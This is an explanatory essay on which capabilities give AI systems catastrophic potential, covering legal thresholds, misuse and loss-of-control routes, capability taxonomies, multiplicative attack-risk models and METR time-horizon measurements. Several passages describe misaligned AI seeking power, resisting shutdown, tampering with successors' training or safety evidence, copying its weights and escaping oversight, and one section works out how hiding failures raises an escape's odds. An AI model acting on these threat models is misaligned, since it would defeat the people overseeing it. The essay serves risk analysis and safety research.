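# Which Capabilities Determine an AI System's Power to Cause Catastrophe

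## What counts as a capacity to cause catastrophe

The catastrophic potential of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the amount of large-scale harm it could do, either when people use it as a tool or through its own actions. This is mainly a concern for general-purpose AI models, which are trained on very large collections of text, images and computer code and can write, program, answer technical questions and operate other software. An AI agent is such a model that uses tools to work on a task with little supervision. Some of the abilities that help chemists and network engineers would be just as useful to people trying to poison others or break into networks.

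Training can also produce abilities that nobody intended. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave this as a reason to test models directly for dangerous skills, a practice now known as dangerous-capability evaluation. Most leading developers run such tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis advised by more than 30 countries and international organisations, counted twelve companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. These frameworks are developers' policies that set out stronger safeguards for models that reach certain levels of ability, called capability thresholds.

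All of this work assumes some view of which abilities matter and how much of each is too much. That view depends on what one counts as a catastrophe.

### How large a harm

California's legislature set a low threshold for catastrophe in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025 and is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations) will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user,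 or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The figure of 50 is a legislative choice, and an earlier draft used 100, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "catastrophic risk" in its frontier safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), to mean something much bigger, "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". In a footnote, the company explains that it intends the plain meaning of the words and handles statutory definitions in separate documents. For novel chemical and biological weapons, the policy does give a scale, an event with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

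Other authors set the threshold in between or higher. Shevlane and colleagues define "extreme" harm as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or political disruption on the order of a war between states. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is about the most severe harm, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Thresholds for catastrophe range from 50 casualties to everyone alive, a factor of more than a hundred million, and the abilities that matter at one end may not matter at the other. Advice as good as a competent chemist's might be enough to reach California's threshold of 50. A plan to kill as many people as a pandemic would probably have to keep working while governments respond to it, and a plan to disempower humanity permanently would have to withstand everyone who tries to reverse it. Shevlane and colleagues point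 out that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail. Skills such as hiding, persisting and resisting shutdown therefore matter more as the threshold rises.

From here on, catastrophe means harm on the scale of mass death, lasting damage to world systems, or permanent loss of human control over AI. This is closer to Anthropic's usage than to California's, and it excludes many disasters that SB 53 would cover.

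### Three routes

Harm of this size could happen if people misuse AI, if an AI system acts against the people running it, or if societies gradually hand decisions over to AI until they can no longer take them back.

Misuse is the easiest case to picture. A terrorist cell, criminal group or state wants to do damage, and the AI system does what its user wants.

In the second case the system is misaligned, meaning that its behaviour conflicts with what its developers or users intend. Carlsmith argues that this could end worse than an ordinary malfunction. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it is not trying to spread, whereas a system that plans, and for which power is useful whatever its goal, would work against the clean-up. Systems that do not seek power can still do a lot of harm, but only as much as their existing power allows, and they do not resist when people intervene. Anthropic's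 policy describes a case in which a model does no visible damage. Working inside an AI company, it might tamper with the training of its successors, or with the evidence about their safety, and so irreversibly raise the odds of a later catastrophe.

Bengio and colleagues call the gradual handover "passive" loss of control, as distinct from the "active" kind, in which systems undermine oversight. Passive loss of control fits badly into existing definitions. SB 53's definition requires a single incident, and Shevlane and colleagues leave such structural risks out of scope because they depend so heavily on factors external to the model. Leaving them out seems right, because no test of a model alone could show how much courts, banks or ministries will come to rely on it.

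The boundary between misuse and misalignment is not sharp either. Someone might instruct a system to undermine human control out of malice or, as Bengio and colleagues suggest, because they believe restricting the system is morally wrong.

### Ability, propensity and access

An AI system's capabilities alone do not cause harm. According to Bengio and colleagues, active loss of control would require three factors: the system has sufficient capabilities, it has a propensity to use them harmfully, and people deploy it where it has, or can get, the opportunity to do so. Propensity here means what a system is likely to do, as opposed to what it could do. Opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are (a power grid, a payments network), on the channels through which the AI can affect them, and on what it has permission to do. Access here means the tools, permissions, money, data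 and trust that a system has or that people give it. An agent with unrestricted access to a cloud computing platform could create new computing resources for itself, or copy its own weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) to another machine. A customer-service chatbot with the same capabilities but no such access could do neither.

More of one condition can make up for less of another. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings requires only "moderate" capacity for autonomous operation and subterfuge, because Anthropic assumes that people rely heavily on the system and have given it extensive access to sensitive assets.

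In cases of misuse, the user has the harmful intention, but the model's tendencies still matter because it may refuse. Shevlane and colleagues therefore say that alignment tests should cover resistance to malicious users. Their rule of thumb for ability, however, disregards these tendencies. It treats a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. This assumption is useful in practice because models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, as Bengio and colleagues report, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. But the rule is incomplete, because whether a model's capabilities suffice also depends on what the user brings. Shevlane and colleagues note that users, hired workers or other AI systems can supply a skill that the model lacks.

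For misuse, the relevant measure of ability is uplift, which is how much an AI system adds to what people could do without it. A model that recites a dangerous fact from a library book provides little uplift. SB 53 reflects this idea by excluding harm to which the model did not materially contribute and risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form elsewhere.

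Any figure for uplift needs to specify the user and the baseline. Anthropic's two weapons thresholds show how much the user matters. The first concerns whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon. The second concerns whether it can replace one of the few hundred or so world-class specialists whom a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new kind of weapon.

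The baseline is easier to overlook. If testers compare each new model only with the one before, every step may look harmless while the total increase grows large. Anthropic avoids this problem by using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its example of "otherwise". California's drafters avoided it by requiring that the public source be something other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose one), so a developer cannot excuse its model by showing that a rival's gives the same answer.

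### Why "general intelligence" does not settle the matter

The terms "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "superintelligence" don't identify which abilities could cause a catastrophe, although much public discussion skips these distinctions and asks when AI will reach one or the other. AGI means roughly human-level ability across the board, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post on an AI safety forum, gives the example of an AI that cannot physically solve a Rubik's cube. It would not match humans in every domain, but this would hardly hold it back, because it could pay or persuade someone to solve the cube. A system might therefore fail a strict test for AGI and still be extremely dangerous.

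It is also unclear whether more intelligence reliably brings more power. Bostrom had argued from human history that a modest enlargement of the brain made one species dominant. *Superintelligence 8*, Katja Grace's 2014 reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, quotes a reply from the computer scientist Ernest Davis that a much larger enlargement before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom compared an advanced AI among humans to a human among mice, and Davis asked whether an elephant among mice might be a better comparison. Carlsmith, who is far more worried than Davis, concedes a similar point, that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

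The forum post proposes a replacement, the "strategically superhuman" agent, which is better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. This includes predicting people, building coalitions, and gathering resources over years. One commenter objected that a brilliant strategist confined to a laptop with little money would achieve little. The reply was that such an agent does not qualify, because strategic action includes having the resources to act. This answers the objection, but it makes access to resources part of ability, so the definition can no longer be used to tell which of the two gives an agent its power.

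### Attempts to list what matters

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made an early and influential attempt to divide superintelligence into kinds. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does but much faster, a collective one consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality one can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. Grace's notes on that chapter, *Superintelligence 5*, compare speed with numbers using the task of finding a fact online. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner. Adding people helps when a task splits into parts, but they also have to communicate with each other. Unlike speed and numbers, quality cannot be counted, and Grace remarks that it is hard to say what multiplying it by some factor would mean.

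Bostrom held that each form could eventually produce the others, which gives them the same "indirect reach". If he is right, the distinctions matter less in the long run, but they still matter a great deal to anyone who hopes to intervene before then.

The same book lists six "superpowers" for an AI trying to take control of the world: intelligence amplification (improving itself), strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI has one of these superpowers only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. That threshold suits a scenario in which a single AI overpowers everyone, but it is much too high for a model that helps a human group build a weapon.

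Carlsmith sets a lower threshold, analyzing systems with three properties. First, they have advanced capabilities, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion. Second, they make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. Third, they have strategic awareness, meaning their models represent the effects of gaining or losing power. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, plans but lacks strategic awareness because its model of the world covers only the board. The definition includes planning and strategic awareness because the argument that a system would seek power as a means to its goals depends on them, so these two properties bear on a system's propensity to cause catastrophe as much as on its ability.

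Carlsmith does not require AGI, and he acknowledges that he includes some systems that may not be very threatening. In a footnote, he doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

Shevlane and colleagues listed dangerous capabilities to test for, rather than to support an argument as earlier work had. They named nine: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (the system knowing that it is a model and whether it is being tested) and self-proliferation (escaping, earning money and running further AI systems on rented computers). They expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several of these and left later research to identify the worst combinations.

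Three years later, that question was still open. Bengio and colleagues list seven capabilities relevant to loss of control, but they call the list non-exhaustive and write that experts do not agree on exactly what combination or level would be required. In February 2026, they judged that existing systems fell short. Such a judgment can be made confidently without knowing the exact threshold while systems are far below it, but it becomes less certain with every improvement. Their confidence also rested partly on agents failing at longer tasks, where progress has since been fast.

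| Kind of ability | Bostrom, in *Superintelligence 8* | Carlsmith | Shevlane and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and strategy | Strategising | Agentic planning; strategy | Long-horizon planning; political strategy | Agentic capabilities |
| Influence on people | Social manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation; deception | Persuasion; deception; theory of mind |
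| Computer attack | Hacking | Hacking | Cyber-offence | Not in the table |
| Science and weapons | Technology research | Scientific research; engineering | Weapons acquisition | Not in the table |
| Building better AI | Intelligence amplification | No separate entry | AI development | Not in the table |
| Earning money | Economic productivity | Business strategy | Part of self-proliferation | Not in the table |
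| Grasp of its own position | No separate entry | Strategic awareness | Situational awareness | Situational awareness |
| Escaping oversight | Part of social manipulation and hacking | No separate entry | Part of self-proliferation | Oversight evasion |
| Copying itself | No separate entry | No separate entry | Self-proliferation | Autonomous replication and adaptation |

The last column has gaps because its list is about loss of control; the same authors discuss cyberattacks and biological weapons at length as forms of misuse. Planning and influence over people appear in all four lists. But agreement that an ability belongs on a list is weak evidence of how much it matters, because these authors drew on one another's ideas and on similar imagined scenarios.

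A stricter test counts a quantity as decisive if changing it, with the others held fixed, strongly changes the chance or the size of a catastrophe. A necessary capability can fail this test. Almost any harmful plan requires a model to understand text, but a model that already reads well may gain very little from reading better. The result also depends on the levels of the other quantities. The commenter who doubted the strategist on a laptop readily agreed that the same system with $10 billion "could do a fair bit of damage".

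## How separate abilities combine into one harmful outcome

The ingredients of a harmful plan mostly multiply, so risk analysts write expected harm as the product of three factors: the number of attempts in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage that a success does. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use the formula

E[H] = N × P × h

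for each type of attack and then add up the types. An AI system can raise N by drawing in new attackers or letting existing ones attack more often. It can raise P by making each attack more likely to work, and h by opening up more valuable targets. Doubling any factor doubles the harm, and when one of them is close to zero, large gains in the others achieve very little.

Expected harm is an average, so a thousand frauds that cost $1 million each count the same as one attack that costs $1 billion, even though only the attack comes close to being a catastrophe. Assessing catastrophic risk therefore also requires estimating how likely a very large h is.

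### When every step has to work

Most serious attacks take several steps. If every step is necessary, the plan's chance of success is the product of the steps' chances. If four steps of a five-step plan each succeed 90% of the time and the fifth succeeds 5% of the time, the plan's chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05, or about 3.3%.

If an AI system raises the weak step's chance of success from 5% to 50%, the whole plan becomes ten times as likely to succeed. If it instead raises a strong step from 90% to 99%, the plan becomes only 1.1 times as likely to succeed, even though failures at that step fall by nine-tenths and the improvement would look impressive on a test. The weak step is the bottleneck step. From these starting points, one extra percentage point there multiplies the plan's chance by 1.2, compared with about 1.01 at a strong step.

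If all four strong steps were certain to succeed, the plan would still have only a 5% chance of success. Anterola and colleagues make this point about biological weapons, where some stages mainly require information and others require materials or practised laboratory skill. Even a great deal of help with information may barely raise the overall chance of success while the physical stages remain likely to fail. If those stages became easier, the same help would matter more. Once the weak step in the example passes 90%, the other steps limit the plan more.

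### Many attempts, and the price of failing

Repeated attempts can make up for a low chance of success. If each attempt has a 3.3% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 works is 1 − (1 − 0.033)^100, or about 96.5%.

This assumes that the attacker can try again after every failure. Suppose instead that each failure brings a 50% chance that someone detects and stops the attacker. The attacker then gets about two tries on average, however many they had planned. The chance of ever succeeding is P / (P + 0.5 × (1 − P)), which is about 6%.

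| Plan | One try | 100 independent tries | Repeated tries, with a 50% chance that each failure ends the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps at 90%, one at 5% | 3.3% | 96% | 6% |
| Weak step raised to 50% | 33% | Over 99.9% | 49% |
| One strong step raised to 99% | 3.6% | 97% | 7% |

Improving the weak step makes little difference to an attacker who can fail safely and try enough times, but when failure is dangerous, it raises the plan from unlikely to succeed to about a 50% chance. Being able to run many copies of a model at once should therefore matter most where failure has little consequence, as when an attacker hunts for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer. Reliability matters more where a mistake alerts someone, as it might for a thief inside a guarded network or an AI system trying to escape its developer's control. Hiding failures also helps. If each failure had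 a 5% chance of being detected instead of 50%, the original plan would eventually succeed about 40% of the time.

Defenders have to notice failures quickly as well as reliably, because a hundred copies that all strike before anyone can react to the first failure again have a chance of success near 96%. The number of separate groups making the attempts also matters, because catching one group does not stop the others. Ten unconnected groups, each with the 6% chance above, would have about a 48% chance of at least one success between them.

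### Substitutes and shared weaknesses

Many steps can be completed in more than one way. A group that lacks a skill may be able to hire someone who has it, and a group with an unreliable method may be able to try more times. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, distinguish steps where an attacker can try every route from steps where taking one route rules out the rest, for example because a failed try would expose the attacker. In the first kind, the step fails only if every route fails. Three independent routes that each have a 5% chance of success give the step about a 14% chance, which would nearly triple the plan above's chance of success. Anterola and colleagues warn that modeling such a step with a single small number understates the risk.

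Failures can also share a cause. Suppose the weak step's 5% is the chance that a method works against a certain defence, and that the method either always works or never does. Then 100 tries raise the plan's chance of success to only about 5%, compared with 96% if the tries were independent. Copies of one model may well fail this way, since they have the same blind spots.

When the same skill helps with several steps of a plan, the whole plan is more likely to succeed than it would be if the steps were independent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, notes that a model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. If two steps each succeed half the time, both succeed 25% of the time when they are independent but 50% of the time when the same skill decides both. Multiplication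 gives the right answer if each number is the chance of a step *given that the earlier steps have worked*. Experts find these conditional chances hard to estimate, and according to the paper, most current risk models assume independence.

### What is still missing after AI has helped

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 analysis by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the same problem in terms of ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. Its height represents how hard it is to reach, not how bad the outcome would be. The ladder is everything the actor can use to reach it, such as money, expertise, materials, staff, legal authority or an audience. Every actor starts with part of a ladder, and AI adds some rungs. How dangerous that help is depends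 on the gap that remains.

An AI system can write propaganda without supplying an audience that trusts it, or explain uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges. It can provide most of what a computer attack requires, because the work happens online. Biological weapons still require materials and laboratory work, and nuclear weapons require specialised facilities and usually the backing of a state. CSIS concludes that in biology and nuclear technology, AI may matter most to groups that already have laboratories or industry.

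This is compatible with the idea that novices gain most from AI, because someone can gain a great deal at one step and remain very unlikely to do any harm. Suppose AI offers a new way to complete a difficult technical step, and it works half the time. A novice who had a 5% chance of completing that step now has about 53%, a tenfold increase. A group whose specialist already had a 50% chance now has 75%, an increase of only half. But if the novice has a 1% chance of obtaining the materials and a 90% chance at each of three other steps, the novice's whole plan still succeeds less than half a percent of the time.

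An attacker who is weak at one step sometimes succeeds at it by luck, and with enough such attackers, some will. The ladder picture doesn't account for this because it treats each gate as either within reach or not.

CSIS wants evaluators to specify the outcome, the actor and what that actor already has, and then identify the bottleneck that the model eases. They should measure the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise, and report which physical constraints and human tasks remain. CSIS also asks whether the same ability helps defenders, which is easy to overlook when listing dangerous capabilities.

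### Putting numbers into the model

SaferAI, a research organisation, has made one of the first systematic attempts to estimate these factors for AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the method that Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe to model nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, it estimates the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage per success, both without AI and with it. It breaks down the chance of success by the steps of an attack, which it takes from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

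The measure of the AI's ability was the hardest task it could solve on one of two benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Cybench has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. No data connect these scores to success in real attacks, so experts have to estimate the link. A SaferAI pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), gives the example of an expert who learns that a model can solve a certain Cybench puzzle and raises their estimate of the chance of success at writing malware by 5%.

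Nine cybersecurity experts estimated every factor in a scenario about ransomware attacks on smaller firms, giving a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their reasoning and estimated again. Because this took so much work, the researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different specialists for the other eight scenarios.

The researchers put the answers into a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities with arrows showing which ones depend on which. Benchmark scores affect the estimated probability of each step, and those probabilities affect the estimate of total harm. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' estimated ranges to calculate a spread of possible annual losses. When a new AI model gets a higher score, analysts can enter it and recalculate.

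With the AI of late 2025, estimated losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated specialists' explanation was that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but part of the fall came from the language model giving narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages. Estimated losses were higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. By July 2026, leading models solved about 93% of one of those benchmarks, Cybench, so Anterola and colleagues rejected it as an indicator.

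To find which factor contributed most to the change, the researchers compared the logarithms of the gains. On this scale, if both improvements to the five-step plan were made at once, the weak step would account for 96% of the combined gain and the strong step for 4%. None of the four factors consistently ranked first across the nine scenarios, but attempts per attacker never did. The simulated specialists' reasons included detection by law enforcement and a lack of infrastructure. This fits the arithmetic for plans where failure has serious consequences, though a language model's reasoning is weak evidence for it.

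The ransomware scenario allowed a direct comparison between people's estimates and a language model's. Their probabilities differed by 6% on average. For unbounded quantities, such as the number of attackers, the language model's estimates were up to 70% lower than people's, and the resulting increases in total risk could differ more than tenfold. Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions.

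*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) presents a simpler model of epidemics started by lone attackers or very small groups, which includes the chance that someone stops them. In the main scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers plan. The number of people capable of an attack rises about elevenfold, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try. The 90% range for the 1.0% estimate is 0.15% to 13%, so its low end equals the central estimate without AI. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimate was an increase from 0.1% to 0.6%.

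*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using larger Bayesian networks to decide when a risk has become too high. These networks can include defensive measures, which SaferAI's models leave out. But Jackson and colleagues point out that a standard network cannot contain loops, which makes it hard to model attackers and defenders who keep reacting to one another. The number of probabilities experts must supply can also grow exponentially as the network becomes more complex.

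### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Participants in the workshop worried that more detailed models could create a "false sense of accuracy". Multiplying uncertain estimates compounds their errors. If N, P and h are each uncertain by a factor of three, their product is uncertain by a factor of about seven when the errors are independent and 27 when they are all in the same direction. There is also no record of AI-enabled catastrophes to check the result against.

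In a comment on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post by the SaferAI researchers, a reader named Fabien suggested asking experts directly for the total, because multiplying separate estimates misses how the factors affect each other. For example, profitable attacks attract more attackers, victims who lose money improve their defences, and the easiest targets run out. If experts agree on all the narrow questions but not on the total, they disagree about how to combine the answers, and the organisers hide that disagreement when they choose the formula themselves.

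The researchers agreed that treating the factors as fixed and independent is a weakness. They replied that experts find narrow questions easier, that experts asked only for a total may each imagine a different attack, and that a total alone doesn't show where the risk comes from. They cited older studies in which breaking a question into parts improved the estimates, but they had not compared the two methods on this problem.

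Fabien seems right about the totals. Doubling P quadruples harm if it also doubles the number of attackers, but leaves harm unchanged if defenders respond by halving P again. The simple product leaves out both reactions, so we can't tell from it whether the total is too high or too low.

Comparisons are more reliable than absolute estimates because unknown factors cancel. A tenfold gain at a bottleneck step multiplies harm by ten whether there are 20 attempts a year or 20,000, provided the gain doesn't change the number of attempts or the damage from each success. Jackson and colleagues observe that two models can give different estimates of annual damage but the same answer about which safeguard would reduce it most.

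Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks. This figure depends on many values they chose themselves and on an estimate of existing cybercrime losses, which could range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their conclusion that public access would add more than $1 billion holds across that whole range, but their conclusion about access for vetted customers does not. Even the first conclusion is weak evidence about catastrophe, because about 73% of the total comes from phishing and other common crimes, and because it compares a year's harm from many attacks with a legal threshold meant for one incident. For biological weapons, they judged the evidence too thin to set a numerical threshold.

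The SaferAI researchers point to nuclear power as a precedent. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. It found that seemingly minor events contributed most to the risk. Critics attacked the study and the Commission partly rejected it in 1979, but the accident at Three Mile Island that year developed from such events. The method later became the foundation of nuclear safety regulation. However, engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, and Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone can do so for general-purpose AI. An AI system, unlike a reactor part, might also change its behaviour to defeat an inspector.

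Without a risk model, people still have to guess what a safety benchmark score implies about real-world risk. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveyed 210 safety benchmarks and found that they typically report a single figure with no margin of error, and that only 36 distinguish between levels of severity. An explicit risk model at least lets others see which assumption they dispute. But its total risk estimate is a poor basis for declaring a system safe, because the model counts only the routes to harm that its builders thought to include.

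## The length of task an AI can finish, and how reliably

Whether an AI agent completes a step of a plan depends heavily on how much work the step involves. An agent that almost always fixes a small bug may rarely succeed at writing a program that would take an engineer a week. The best-known measure of this is the time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), a paper from METR, a nonprofit research organisation that tests AI systems, introduced the measure.

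The hours in a time horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. An agent with a time horizon of 27 hours may finish a task of that difficulty much sooner.

### Measuring a time horizon

METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks. Most of the tasks are in software, including cybersecurity and machine learning, and they take from one second to more than 20 hours. METR (2026) defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful people's times, an average suited to quantities that differ by multiples. If nobody finished or tried the task, a researcher estimates its length.

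The AI agent then attempts each task, usually eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the chance of success p on a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Each AI model has its own fitted values of h and β. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β describes how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so with β = 1 it is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

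The best model in the 2025 study, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon of leading models had been doubling about every seven months. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

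The growth rate is better established than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results in several ways to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. If every task's length is wrong by the same factor, all the horizons change by that factor and their growth rate stays the same. An error that increases with task length could distort the growth rate, and this could happen if stronger testers took the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check whether they did.

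The horizon estimate for an individual model becomes very uncertain when the model can do most of the tasks in the suite. METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, but none took longer than 30 hours. A month later, it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the model solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours.

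The same model's horizon also depended on the choice of tasks, falling to about seven hours without those METR had made public. Its occasional failures on very easy tasks also distorted the fitted curve. When METR counted every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve could then be steeper. The new tasks behind the 27-hour figure relieve the shortage of hard problems but make it risky to compare that figure directly with earlier ones. Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in March that horizons on tasks like the old ones would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

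### From 50% success to 99%

When a failure could alert defenders, the length of task that an agent can finish 80% or 99% of the time matters more than the length it can finish 50% of the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to work this out. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of human work, however far it has already got. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then

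success = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the 50% time horizon. Radioactive decay follows the same formula, with T as the half-life. Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success, so an agent that finishes 27-hour tasks half the time would finish 54-hour tasks a quarter of the time.

The formula also gives the longest task an agent can do with success rate p, which is T × log₂(1/p). With T at 27 hours, that is about 8.7 hours (27 × 0.322) for an 80% success rate, about 23 minutes (27 × 0.0145 hours) for 99%, and a little over two minutes for 99.9%. Each further nine in the success rate divides the length by about ten.

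Ord's explanation was that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, that failing any of them fails the whole task, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. The formula fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured figure was about 25%, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

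The fit is worse for Claude Opus 4.6, a later model. Its 80% horizon was a little over one hour, about 10% of its 50% horizon of 12 hours. The slips on easy tasks explain part of the poor fit, since the ratio rises to roughly a quarter without them. The table applies Ord's formula and two versions of METR's curve to an agent with a 27-hour horizon.

| | Constant failure rate | METR's curve, with the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | METR's curve, with the 80% horizon a tenth of the 50% horizon (Claude Opus 4.6) |
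|---|---|---|---|
| Task length at 50% success | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| Task length at 80% success | 8.7 hours | 6.8 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Task length at 90% success | 4.1 hours | 3 hours | 42 minutes |
| Task length at 99% success | 23 minutes | 16 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| Chance of finishing a 270-hour task | 0.1% | 9% | 20% |

Compared with what Ord's formula predicts, an agent with the shallowest curve is much less dependable on short tasks but about 200 times as likely to finish a very long one. Both ends of the table are extrapolations, because eight attempts at a task are too few to distinguish a 95% success rate from a 99% one, and a suite with no tasks longer than 30 hours provides no direct evidence about 270-hour tasks.

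If agents can recover from errors, their success rate would fall more slowly as tasks get longer. An agent that sees a test fail and fixes its code has made a mistake but can still finish the task. People seem to recover well. In METR's 2025 data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would then give them about 6% at 12 hours, but they managed more than 20%. Other analysts later fitted more flexible curves to the results for AI agents, and in 2026 Ord gave up the hypothesis of a constant failure rate and concluded that agents' failure rates decline as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes the retraction and argues that METR's curves can't support the new conclusion either.

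Zhao objects that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, but its half-life is one hour on half of the tasks and 100 hours on the rest. It will finish about 75% of one-hour tasks and 47% of ten-hour tasks. A single constant rate that matched the 75% figure would predict only 5% for ten-hour tasks. The averages therefore make the agent seem less likely to fail the longer it works, although its failure rate doesn't fall during any single task. Ord had raised the same possibility in a 2025 footnote.

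Zhao gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of arithmetic with either 24 or 48 steps. The first 24 steps were the same in both. The model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to account for most of the difference. A second small model also did worse on the same opening steps when the task was longer. So a longer task can be harder even in its early steps, which Ord's formula leaves out. Leading agents working on real projects may behave quite differently from small models doing arithmetic, but the result is a reason to distrust any formula that assumes the early steps are equally hard however long the task is.

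The estimate of 23 minutes at 99% reliability is rough and may be too high. A safer conclusion is that near-certain success is limited to tasks far shorter than the 50% horizon, because all three curves show this.

### Judgement, real work and opponents

METR's main tasks have answers that a computer can check. Developers can train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many times and successful attempts shape its later behaviour. Such training is harder when success is ill-defined or takes months to show, as it does when a scientist chooses a new research direction.

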